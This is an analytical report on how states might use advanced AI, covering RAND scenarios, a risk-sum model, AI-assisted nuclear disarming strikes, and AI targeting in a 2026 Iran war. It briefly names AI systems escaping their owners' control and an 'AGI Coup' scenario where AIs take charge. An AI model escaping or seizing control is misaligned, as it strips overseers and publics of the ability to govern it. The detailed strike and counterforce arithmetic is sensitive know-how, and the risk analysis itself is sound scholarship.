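# How governments might use advanced AI, and why the choice of use matters for catastrophic risk

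## What a government would acquire and what counts as using it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work only people could do until recently, such as writing programs, planning operations or designing experiments. Private companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. International security analysts have begun to ask what would happen if a government gained control of a system that could do most skilled mental work. Some think it could overturn the balance of power between states, and some fear a catastrophe.

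Much of the writing on advanced AI is about who will acquire it first, but a government that had such a system would still have to decide what to do with it. It could use the same system to help disarm a rival or to find and repair weak points in its own power grid, and these uses would pose very different dangers to everyone else. Analysts disagree about how much of the danger comes from that choice and how much comes from possessing the system at all.

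### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Some definitions are stricter. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) requires performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The definition can affect policy advice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on a sudden advance in AI. It reports that their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what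 they took AGI to be.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Neither term has an agreed threshold.

A catastrophe is death or destruction on the scale of a major war or worse, or a lasting loss of people's ability to govern themselves. A government could cause such a loss without killing many people.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over its rivals in every form of power and keep that position. It is a relation between states, so two rivals with equally good superintelligence would have no such advantage over each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes how people who expect such a lead think it would arise. In their view, once AI can do AI research, better systems will speed up the development of still better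 ones, so a small gap will widen, and the leader will then convert it into weapons and industrial output. Other experts in the survey expect AI to take over much human work without letting one actor prevail over the rest.

### Where the technology stands in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases between 9 and 18 November, including Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, Gemini 4 Neon from Google, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with software tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On another test, AutomationBench, Anthropic reports 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

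That unevenness is typical. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's new model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, calls AI abilities "spiky" in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* and considers the systems already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics. The models of November 2026 therefore seem to meet the definition of AGI above in some fields but not in others.

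In September, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* still described superintelligence as not yet achieved, and cited a forecast of one to ten years. Turner guesses a year to 18 months. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts think it may come as soon as 2027.

### How a state comes to hold it

The simplest way for a government to acquire advanced AI is to buy access. All eight of the November models run on computers that the vendor or its cloud partners control, and no customer can download them, so the buyer gets a service that others can filter, reprice or withdraw. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its new model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations that pass its checks and to certain business customers. It has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027,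 which is a short planning horizon for a defence ministry. Vendors may also restrict military or police use in their contracts. A government's rivals can often buy the same access, unless the vendor or the law shuts them out.

A government can instead direct a company, through anything from close partnership to something near a takeover. A state might go that far if AI turns out to be much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, as in "The New '90s", one of the futures that Pavel and colleagues describe. In that future, the US government decides to control development itself and prevent the technology from spreading. It imposes strict security on the laboratories, and foreign competitors fall more than a year behind. Unlike a state that only buys access, one that directs the company decides who else may have the model.

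A government that built its own system would not depend on the companies, but it would have to find the chips, electricity and researchers itself, which would take a lot of money. Pavel and colleagues cite US government spending on AI of $4.5 billion in one year, at a time when Microsoft alone expected to spend $80 billion in a financial year. A state with less money might try to steal a model instead. A trained model consists mostly of a file of numbers, called its weights, so anyone who copies that file has the model, though running it at scale still takes a great many chips.

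### From possession to use

A firm can have advanced AI before any state is able to use it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, RAND vice-president Mitre (2025) draws on the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. In a shorter version, Mitre notes that government is not developing AI itself, and that to learn what AI is good for, agencies first need enough computing power, the right networks and operators who can experiment. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, by quoting former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, who said that a feast is no help to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

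This history could be a poor guide to AI, because past inventions did not improve themselves. If AI systems do help develop better ones, a state that adopts AI late may be unable to catch up with the leader. Even so, an official has to assign the model to a task.

A state uses AI when its officials apply it to some purpose of the state, or threaten to. Threats count because they can change what another government does even if the system never runs. The mere existence of a model on a company's servers does not count as use, even if it worries other governments.

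### Two maps of what could follow

Mitre sorts the national security problems of AGI into five:

- Wonder weapons: a sudden capability that decides a conflict, for example a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back by the same means.
- Systemic shifts: wide adoption changes the terms of military competition, such as the contest between those who hide and those who search, or between a few precise weapons and masses of cheap ones.
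- Empowered nonexperts: AGI coaches people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- Artificial entities: a system acts with enough autonomy to count as an independent player in world affairs, perhaps against its designers' wishes.
- Instability: the race itself raises tension, and states act on what they believe a rival has.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts depend mainly on what the government that owns the AGI does. The other problems depend on it much less, because they involve nonexperts misusing the technology, an artificial entity acting by itself, or instability that can set in while everyone is still trying to get AGI.

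Pavel and colleagues examine outcomes in more depth in their scenario study. They reviewed the literature, drafted possible futures, and revised them after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. They arrange the resulting eight scenarios by how many actors develop AGI and who gains power.

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
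| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the coalition scenario the United States and its allies spread AGI through their own economies and keep the best chips from their rivals. In Cold War 2 the United States and China are roughly equal, and each is too suspicious to cooperate on safety. In The Wild Frontier AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and radicals all have it. The Corked Bottle begins with an accident and leads to a treaty that both great powers quietly evade. China does best in Authoritarian Advantage, where it exports surveillance systems while the United States is preoccupied with unemployment and unrest. In The AGI Coup the AI systems take charge. In Mushroom Cloud Computing a China that fears permanent decline takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan.

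Pavel and colleagues conclude that centralisation, meaning how few actors develop AGI, is perhaps the most crucial factor. That would make who possesses AGI more important than how they use it. The four different endings in each row of their table are not evidence against this, because they built the grid to have an ending in every cell and chose scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood. Their explanations of why the endings differ are more useful. They attribute some differences to choices a government makes, such as whether to share the benefits or whom to deny chips. They attribute others to conditions it has to accept: how much AGI costs to build, whether it favours attack, and whether anyone can keep it under control.

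### Six kinds of use

People who agree that a decisive advantage is coming disagree about what its holder should do. Amadori and colleagues found that some envisage a disabling strike, or the threat of one, to stop all other AI programmes. Others want a coalition of democracies to use its lead to apply diplomatic pressure. Amadori and colleagues also quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against the spread of the technology.

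Uses in war, in the economy and at home bring the number of kinds to six. The entries below compare them on five features and are rough judgements about a typical case.

| Use | Target | Speed | Reversibility | Visibility | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming strike | A rival's means of retaliation | Minutes to days | Almost none | Secret, then obvious | A leader and a few commanders |
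| Conduct of war | Enemy forces | Hours to months | Low | High | Leaders, officers and troops |
| Economic growth and access | Own industry, foreign customers | Years | Moderate | Mostly open | Firms, regulators, often a legislature |
| Pressure on other states | A foreign government | Days to years | Fairly high until someone acts | Often private | A leader and some officials |
| Control at home | The state's own people | Months to years | Low once opponents cannot organise | Partly hidden | A leader and the security services |
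| Defence and sharing | Own networks, public health, partners | Months to years | High | Mostly open | Many agencies, often other states |

Speed and reversibility together determine whether anyone can correct a mistake. Visibility affects which uses other states can respond to and which they may wrongly suspect. Anyone whose agreement is required could refuse, and there may be fewer such people if machines replace officers or officials.

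Each kind of use describes a purpose, not a tool. Mitre asks what the US government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand. The same programmers could patch hospital networks or break into a rival's command system, and an outside observer might not be able to tell which they were preparing for.

### The claim as a sum

The claim that use matters has a simple mathematical form. Let C be a catastrophe and u the main use to which a state puts its AI. Then

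P(C) = Σ P(u) × P(C | u)

The probability of catastrophe is the probability of each use multiplied by the probability of catastrophe given that use, summed over all uses. The sum is exact only if the uses cover every case without overlapping, so u stands for the main use, and "no use" needs its own line.

Suppose two states have identical AI but different leaders and institutions. Every number here is invented, and only the arithmetic is meant seriously.

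| Main use | P(C given use) | State A: P(use) | A's risk | State B: P(use) | B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming strike | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Conduct of war | 20% | 15% | 3.0% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Economic growth and access | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Pressure on other states | 10% | 30% | 3.0% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Control at home | 15% | 20% | 3.0% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Defence and sharing | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.6% |
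| No use | 0% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | 12.0% | 100% | 4.0% |

State A is three times as dangerous as State B, although they have the same technology. Pressuring other states adds more to the danger from A than a disarming strike does, because A is much more likely to try pressure than a strike.

The formula would hold whether or not the claim were true, so it is not evidence for the claim. The claim is true only if the uses differ a good deal in how dangerous they are and states with equal capability are really free to choose differently. The RAND exercise gives some reason to doubt the second condition. Predd and colleagues saw participants who believed that AGI gives a first-mover advantage recommend a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This finding comes from a simulation, but it suggests that beliefs about the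 technology can push a government towards particular uses.

Two larger doubts concern what the table leaves out. The first is that rivals may attack out of fear before the owner has used anything. This would be a preventive war, which the attacker starts because it expects to be weaker later. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position in their war scenario with Japan's before Pearl Harbor, though they add that China's nuclear weapons and trade ties might restrain it. The second is whether a race would be destabilising. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, Sarah Kreps makes a case that faster development could enhance stability.

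The other doubt is that the systems may escape control whatever their owner intends. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave such a warning in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND rehearsals of a crisis of this general kind with a simulated National Security Council committee.

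Both doubts add a risk that comes with possession. If that risk is r, and it arises before the choice of use can matter, the total risk is r + (1 − r) × the sum above. If r is 20%, another invented figure, State A's risk is 29.6% and State B's is 23.2%. If r is 50%, they are 56% and 52%, and the choice of use makes little difference to the total. But r need not be equal for the two states. A rival that expects a disarming strike has more reason to attack early than one that expects trade, and a government that hands weapons to systems it has barely tested gives them more opportunity to escape its control.

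## A disarming strike against a nuclear-armed rival

A disarming strike would destroy or paralyse a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. It is the most ambitious kind of first strike, which is any attack, nuclear or not, that aims to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A state that could count on success could threaten any nuclear power with little fear of retaliation, so the military case for a decisive strategic advantage depends heavily on whether AI would make such a strike possible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting position a "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from "subnuclear dominance", in which cyberweapons or new drones let a state subdue its opponents but leave their nuclear deterrent intact.

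The argument is older than advanced AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. Under mutually assured destruction, each of two states could devastate the other even after suffering a first strike.

### Second-strike capability

A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. The size of its arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive and whether anyone could still order a launch. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described how different states maintain this capability in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The United States spreads its weapons across silos,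 submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that can move between hiding places.

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon explains how nuclear weapons change the balance of power. He compares a war between major powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares enough can outbid a strong one. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A stronger state that could disarm North Korea could again win a war even if it cared less about the outcome.

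### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose a state has 300 warheads and an attack destroys 95% of them. That would be a triumph in most military operations, but the 15 remaining warheads could each destroy much of a city.

An attacker who will accept no retaliation has to destroy every target. If the attacker has a chance p of destroying each of n targets, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is pⁿ.

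| Chance of destroying each target | 20 targets | 100 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

To be 99% sure of destroying all 100 targets, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance of destroying each one. Some targets also matter far more than others. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing one submarine could leave two thirds of a 300-warhead arsenal intact.

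Strikes on different targets would probably not fail independently, because the same sensors, software and intelligence would guide them all. In an invented example with 100 targets, there is a 90% chance that the attacker's plan is sound, which gives each strike a 99.9% chance of success. There is a 10% chance that the defender has fooled the sensors, which lowers each strike's chance to 90%. The average is about 98.9% per target. If failures were independent, that average would give the attacker a 33% chance of destroying every target. With the shared flaw, the chance is about 81%, but if the sensors have been fooled, about ten targets survive, whereas independent failures would usually leave one or two. For the same average success rate, shared failures therefore make complete success more likely and make failure much worse.

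The attacker also has to hit all its targets at nearly the same moment. If the defender notices an attack on one submarine, it can order the others to fire.

How sure would a leader need to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a break-even condition for a nuclear first strike:

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability of success, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation and I the loss from making the attempt itself. If I is small enough to ignore, a 37% chance of success justifies a strike only if the value of victory is at least 1.7 times the damage from retaliation. At 90%, the value of victory need only be a ninth of that damage. A leader who thinks retaliation would be a hundred times as bad as victory would be good needs about a 99% chance of success. The formula therefore rules out a strike only if the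 leader dreads retaliation a great deal or has little confidence in the plan. It also treats retaliation as a single fixed loss, although losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that some have collided with each other underwater.

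AI could help an attacker find submarines by combining faint signals that people would miss, from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that might pick up a submarine's wake. It could also steer underwater drones. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects satellites to reveal submarines only for a time, and thinks that only underwater drones could follow them consistently. This would take an enormous number of drones, and most current ones have little endurance. Some sensors would have to be placed in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Russia and China generally keep their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect.

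Analysts disagree about how close the United States came to being able to disarm the Soviet Union during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were louder than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy writes that this never came close to allowing a disarming strike. Pimpale is less sure in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* He cites a secret 1983 US study which found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, and he says the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time.

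AI is better suited to finding truck-mounted missiles. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can go through, and many pictures of the launchers are public, some from parades in Beijing. Software trained on this material could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and then bombard, by orders of magnitude. An attacker might not need the software in peacetime. Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep these trucks in garrisons at known locations until they raise their alert level. Only a handful of submarines at sea would then be in unknown positions, so he thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible version of a disarming strike.

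Once the trucks disperse, the defender can hide them cheaply by stretching netting over roads, building tunnels and decoys, or moving launchers at night and under cloud. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI may help the defender hide more than it helps the attacker search, by acting as a "fog of war machine". Hendrycks and colleagues list such a machine as a possible superweapon, since it could also mask an attacker's intentions. Both may be right, but the attacker has to find every weapon, so the defender needs to hide only a few well.

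### Stopping the order to retaliate

An attacker could try to prevent a rival from firing its nuclear weapons instead of destroying them. The American network for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars and mobile command posts. AI that finds software flaws quickly could help an attacker blind the warning systems or delay orders. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess from outside.

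A successful cyberattack would mostly gain the attacker time. Fearon expects the damage to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. The weapons themselves are harder to hack. Goldstein and Salib (2025) say in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons are not networked and that nobody can hack them directly. Fearon proposes isolating command systems more rigorously than states do now and protecting the remaining radio links with printed tables of random codes.

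An attacker would also have trouble testing its plan. It cannot rehearse on the rival's real network, because the rival might mistake the intrusion for the start of a war. It would have to rehearse on a model built from what its spies had learned, and it might not find out what they had missed until the day of the attack.

Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system known as Dead Hand, built to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected signs that the leadership was gone. An attacker that cut off the leadership of a state with such a system could trigger the launch it was trying to prevent.

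### Stopping the missiles that remain

After a disarming strike, missile defence would only need to stop the rival's surviving weapons, not a full-scale attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a truly effective defence would let a state strike first without fear of retribution even if some of the rival's weapons survived. The 95% strike described above would be enough if the defence could stop the remaining 15 warheads.

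Present American defences could not reliably stop all 15 warheads. Pimpale estimates that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. That allows about three shots at each warhead. If the shots are independent and there are no decoys, the chance of stopping all 15 is about 21%. Seven shots at each, or 105 interceptors, would raise it to about 95%. But if each warhead came with nine decoys that the defence could not distinguish from it, the same protection would take 1,050 interceptors.

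AI could improve these odds by predicting trajectories faster, sorting warheads from decoys and helping to design cheaper interceptors. But it would have to learn what decoys look like from data that rivals have good reason to hide or falsify. An interceptor in orbit could hit a missile before it releases its warheads and decoys, but the defender would need interceptors above every possible launch site at all times. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbital interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in space and thousands on the ground.

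Whether anyone could afford that depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence loses. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile's stayed the same, the defence would win. That would take a hundredfold reduction, but the same article predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by an order of magnitude. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, before allowing for decoys and misses. In the longer essay, Pimpale writes of "orders of magnitude", which would be enough.

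Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory and leave them there.

### Where the two sides disagree

According to Goldstein and Salib, Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent systems could locate a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Hendrycks and colleagues argue more generally that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, including the invention of weapons nobody can foresee. Pimpale's scenario doesn't require superintelligence. He assumes that in the mid-2030s AI can do most computer programming and almost all routine office work, and that either the United States or China has a significant lead. The leading country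 then builds known kinds of satellites, interceptors and missiles in far greater numbers.

Fearon objects to arguments that allow AI any ability consistent with the laws of physics, because they make meaningful discussion of policy impossible. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. He thinks planning a disarming strike is one example, because thousands of uncertain steps have to go right the first time. Geist goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Fearon's objection applies less to Pimpale's plan, which relies more on mass production than on unknown inventions, but the plan still has to work on the first attempt. Pimpale does not include testing among his six requirements for a successful strike.

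Much of the disagreement is about speed. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to achieve a disarming capability, and could keep improving its designs faster than the defender could respond. Some defences take much longer. Construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which doubts that states could stay ahead of AI-assisted attackers at such a pace. But a defender can put up netting, make decoys and keep more of its existing forces on alert much sooner, and without advanced AI of its own. The attacker, meanwhile, has to launch satellites, run factories and train crews. Pimpale accepts that beyond some point better AI would stop speeding up this work, because people could not run the experiments fast enough.

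The sceptics' case is weakest where the attacker needs no new hardware. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites, but Winter-Levy concedes that they might not notice a sudden improvement in the software a state uses to analyse the intelligence it already collects. They might then start hiding their launchers too late. Such an improvement would help more in finding truck-mounted launchers than submarines, because satellites can photograph trucks.

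The two sides also differ on how certain of success a leader would need to be. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the answer is close to 100%, partly because academics have long argued that a strike destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons achieves nothing useful, since the remaining 10% would devastate the United States. US government policy has long followed a rival view, called damage limitation. Its supporters think that losing two cities is far less bad than losing twenty, and that a state which can limit its losses can make more credible threats. Pimpale's interceptors would have to be nearly perfect to matter much to a leader who held the academic view, but they could matter much sooner to one who believed in damage limitation, especially during a war or under an authoritarian government that was more willing to absorb losses.

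Lalwani suspects that a president would have some doubt about an AI system that purported to locate all of China's nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises the opposite worry, that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. Fearon's point about testing seems more important than either. He does not see how an AI system could reliably estimate the probability of success. If a leader were given an estimate of 99%, it would come from a model that nobody had checked against a real disarming strike, since there has never been one.

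*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that success would be too uncertain to justify the risk. On this account, nuclear weapons give their owner time to make its forces harder to destroy. China could use that time because it has its own AI industry. Russia has almost none and would gradually fall behind. The smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them.

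Whether AI will end nuclear deterrence depends on which state is attacked. A strike that left Russia or China unable to retaliate looks unlikely unless the attacker gains a lead of several years and the victim does very little to counter it. A successful strike on a state with a few dozen warheads is much easier to imagine, if the attacker also has missile defence. These judgements are tentative because, as Pimpale notes, much of the information needed for a proper calculation is classified.

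### From an attempt to a catastrophe

If a disarming strike partly failed, the rival would probably fire its surviving weapons at the attacker's cities. Fifteen warheads could kill millions of people, and the attacker would then have to decide whether to fire again at a country that still had some warheads left.

Even a successful strike could be a catastrophe. Pimpale acknowledges that a perfect strike with Cold War weapons would probably have killed tens of millions of people in the target country through fallout. He argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and reduce deaths to tens of thousands, which he places well within the range of wars that states are willing to start. A less deadly strike would thus be easier for a leader to order. The defeated country would still be at the attacker's mercy, and its people might permanently lose the ability to govern themselves.

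Fearon doubts that a leader would calmly plan such a strike. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Miles Brundage, in the same Perry World House collection, warns that a state that believed its deterrent was about to fail could feel compelled to attack before that happened. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

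A frightened state could also change how it controls its weapons, long before any crisis. It could move to launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. Pimpale expects states to rely on this more heavily even before their rival has finished building anything. In the United States, as far as is publicly known, only the president can order a launch, and Goldstein and Salib suggest that the government might delegate this authority if it feared assassination by drones. More states might build their own versions of Dead Hand. In the most extreme case Goldstein and Salib consider, a weak state threatens to detonate a hidden stockpile on the spot, which no missile defence could prevent and which might cause a nuclear winter.

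All these measures protect the ability to retaliate, but they also make a mistaken or unauthorised launch more likely. Suppose, to take invented figures, that launch on warning raises the chance of such a launch from 0.1% to 1% a year. The risk over ten years would then be nearly 10% instead of about 1%, even if nobody attempted a disarming strike or ever meant to.

This part of the danger comes with possession, since a rival can take these steps before the owner has used anything.

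### Built, announced or held back

The same equipment can protect a second-strike capability or threaten one. Russia and China could use underwater sensors near their own coasts to guard their submarines, but similar sensors placed where a rival's submarines patrol would help to hunt them. A few dozen interceptors might stop a single missile from North Korea, while many thousands could lead Russia to believe that the United States was preparing to strike first and intercept the missiles that survived.

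Pimpale compares a state that hides its preparations for a disarming strike with one that makes them public. If the state hides them, the rival builds no countermeasures and a strike is more likely to succeed. But a secret capability cannot frighten the rival into giving way, so it is useful only if the state attacks. A rival whose spies discovered the secret would therefore have good reason to expect an attack. If the state announces its capability, the rival might yield without a fight. It might also disperse its launchers, build more warheads and shorten the time it allows for decisions. An announcement can provoke these reactions even if the equipment does not work or does not exist, which is one reason Lalwani advises governments to be careful when talking about wonder weapons.

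If a state decides not to build the satellites and interceptors, a rival can see that they are missing and has less reason to put its own forces on high alert. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and a government that had chosen not to use its analysis tools on a rival's launchers would have little way to prove it.

Openly deployed defences have already produced one such reaction. According to Fearon, American missile defences and the US withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them appear to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop weapons like Poseidon. This gave the United States a new kind of nuclear weapon to worry about, even though it had not struck Russia or come close to being able to stop a Russian attack.

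## Faster warfare and decisions handed to machines

A government can benefit from AI in war without a disarming strike, by using it to do the ordinary work of armed forces faster so that the enemy has less time to react. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, called this operating at "machine speed". The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists it among the reasons militaries adopt AI.

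The United States already uses AI this way, most visibly in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. China appears to want to do the same. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found that the military was seeking AI for the whole sequence from surveillance to targeting.

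### From sensor to strike

Soldiers call that sequence the "kill chain". Suppose a satellite photographs a walled compound near a port. Imagery specialists identify it as a naval barracks, and intelligence analysts enter it in a database. Planners decide whether destroying it would help the campaign. Targeting staff choose a weapon, lawyers check the attack against the law of war, a commander approves it and a crew launches. If the compound is no longer a barracks, each of these people has some chance of noticing.

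| Step | What AI can take over | What people may stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Combining images, radar and intercepted signals | Looking at the original pictures |
| Identification | Labelling objects and places | Asking how old a label is |
| Target list | Ranking targets by importance | Arguing over whether a target is worth attacking |
| Weapon and legal review | Recommending a weapon, drafting the legal justification | Looking for reasons against the attack |
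| Approval | Presenting a finished plan | Refusing |
| Strike | Guiding the weapon, deciding when to fire | Calling it off |

An AI system remains an adviser only if an officer has the time, information and authority to reject its proposals. Under time pressure, the officer still approves every strike but can no longer check most of them. Under full delegation, people set the rules in advance, and the system attacks without anyone approving the specific target.

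A simple formula shows how much the time for review matters:

wrong strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of proposed targets, e the share that are wrong, and c the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch. In an invented example, staff propose 100 targets, 1% are wrong, and careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.2. If AI halves the error rate to 0.5% but proposes 1,000 targets, and hurried reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, the expected number rises to 4, compared with 5 if there were no reviewers.

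Some of that increase comes from the larger number of targets. A slower campaign might eventually have struck all 1,000 as well, and it would then have made two wrong strikes instead of four. But hurried approval is much closer to full delegation than to careful review, even though a person signs for every strike. That person can still halt the campaign after the first mistake if someone notices it in time.

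### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American system is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's model Claude runs inside Maven, where it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications. A writer who published a book on Maven told the Carnegie Endowment that every US combatant command now has the system.

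American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One reviewer working nonstop would have had 86 seconds per target, and ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes. The real reviewers probably had longer, because they prepared many targets before the war began. By the third week, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, counted more than 6,000 targets, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports. The summary adds that about 20 people did in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), written by Bloomberg reporters, gives a more modest account from officials, who said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several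 minutes.

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168.

Anyone with satellite images can check part of what went wrong. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 the two were walled off from each other and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The school also had its own website.

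The rest comes mainly from officials who anonymously described to Bloomberg an internal investigation that the Pentagon has not published. They said the main intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Staff fed the old entry into Maven, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why.

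The Pentagon had also lost many of the people who might have asked about the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, and it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

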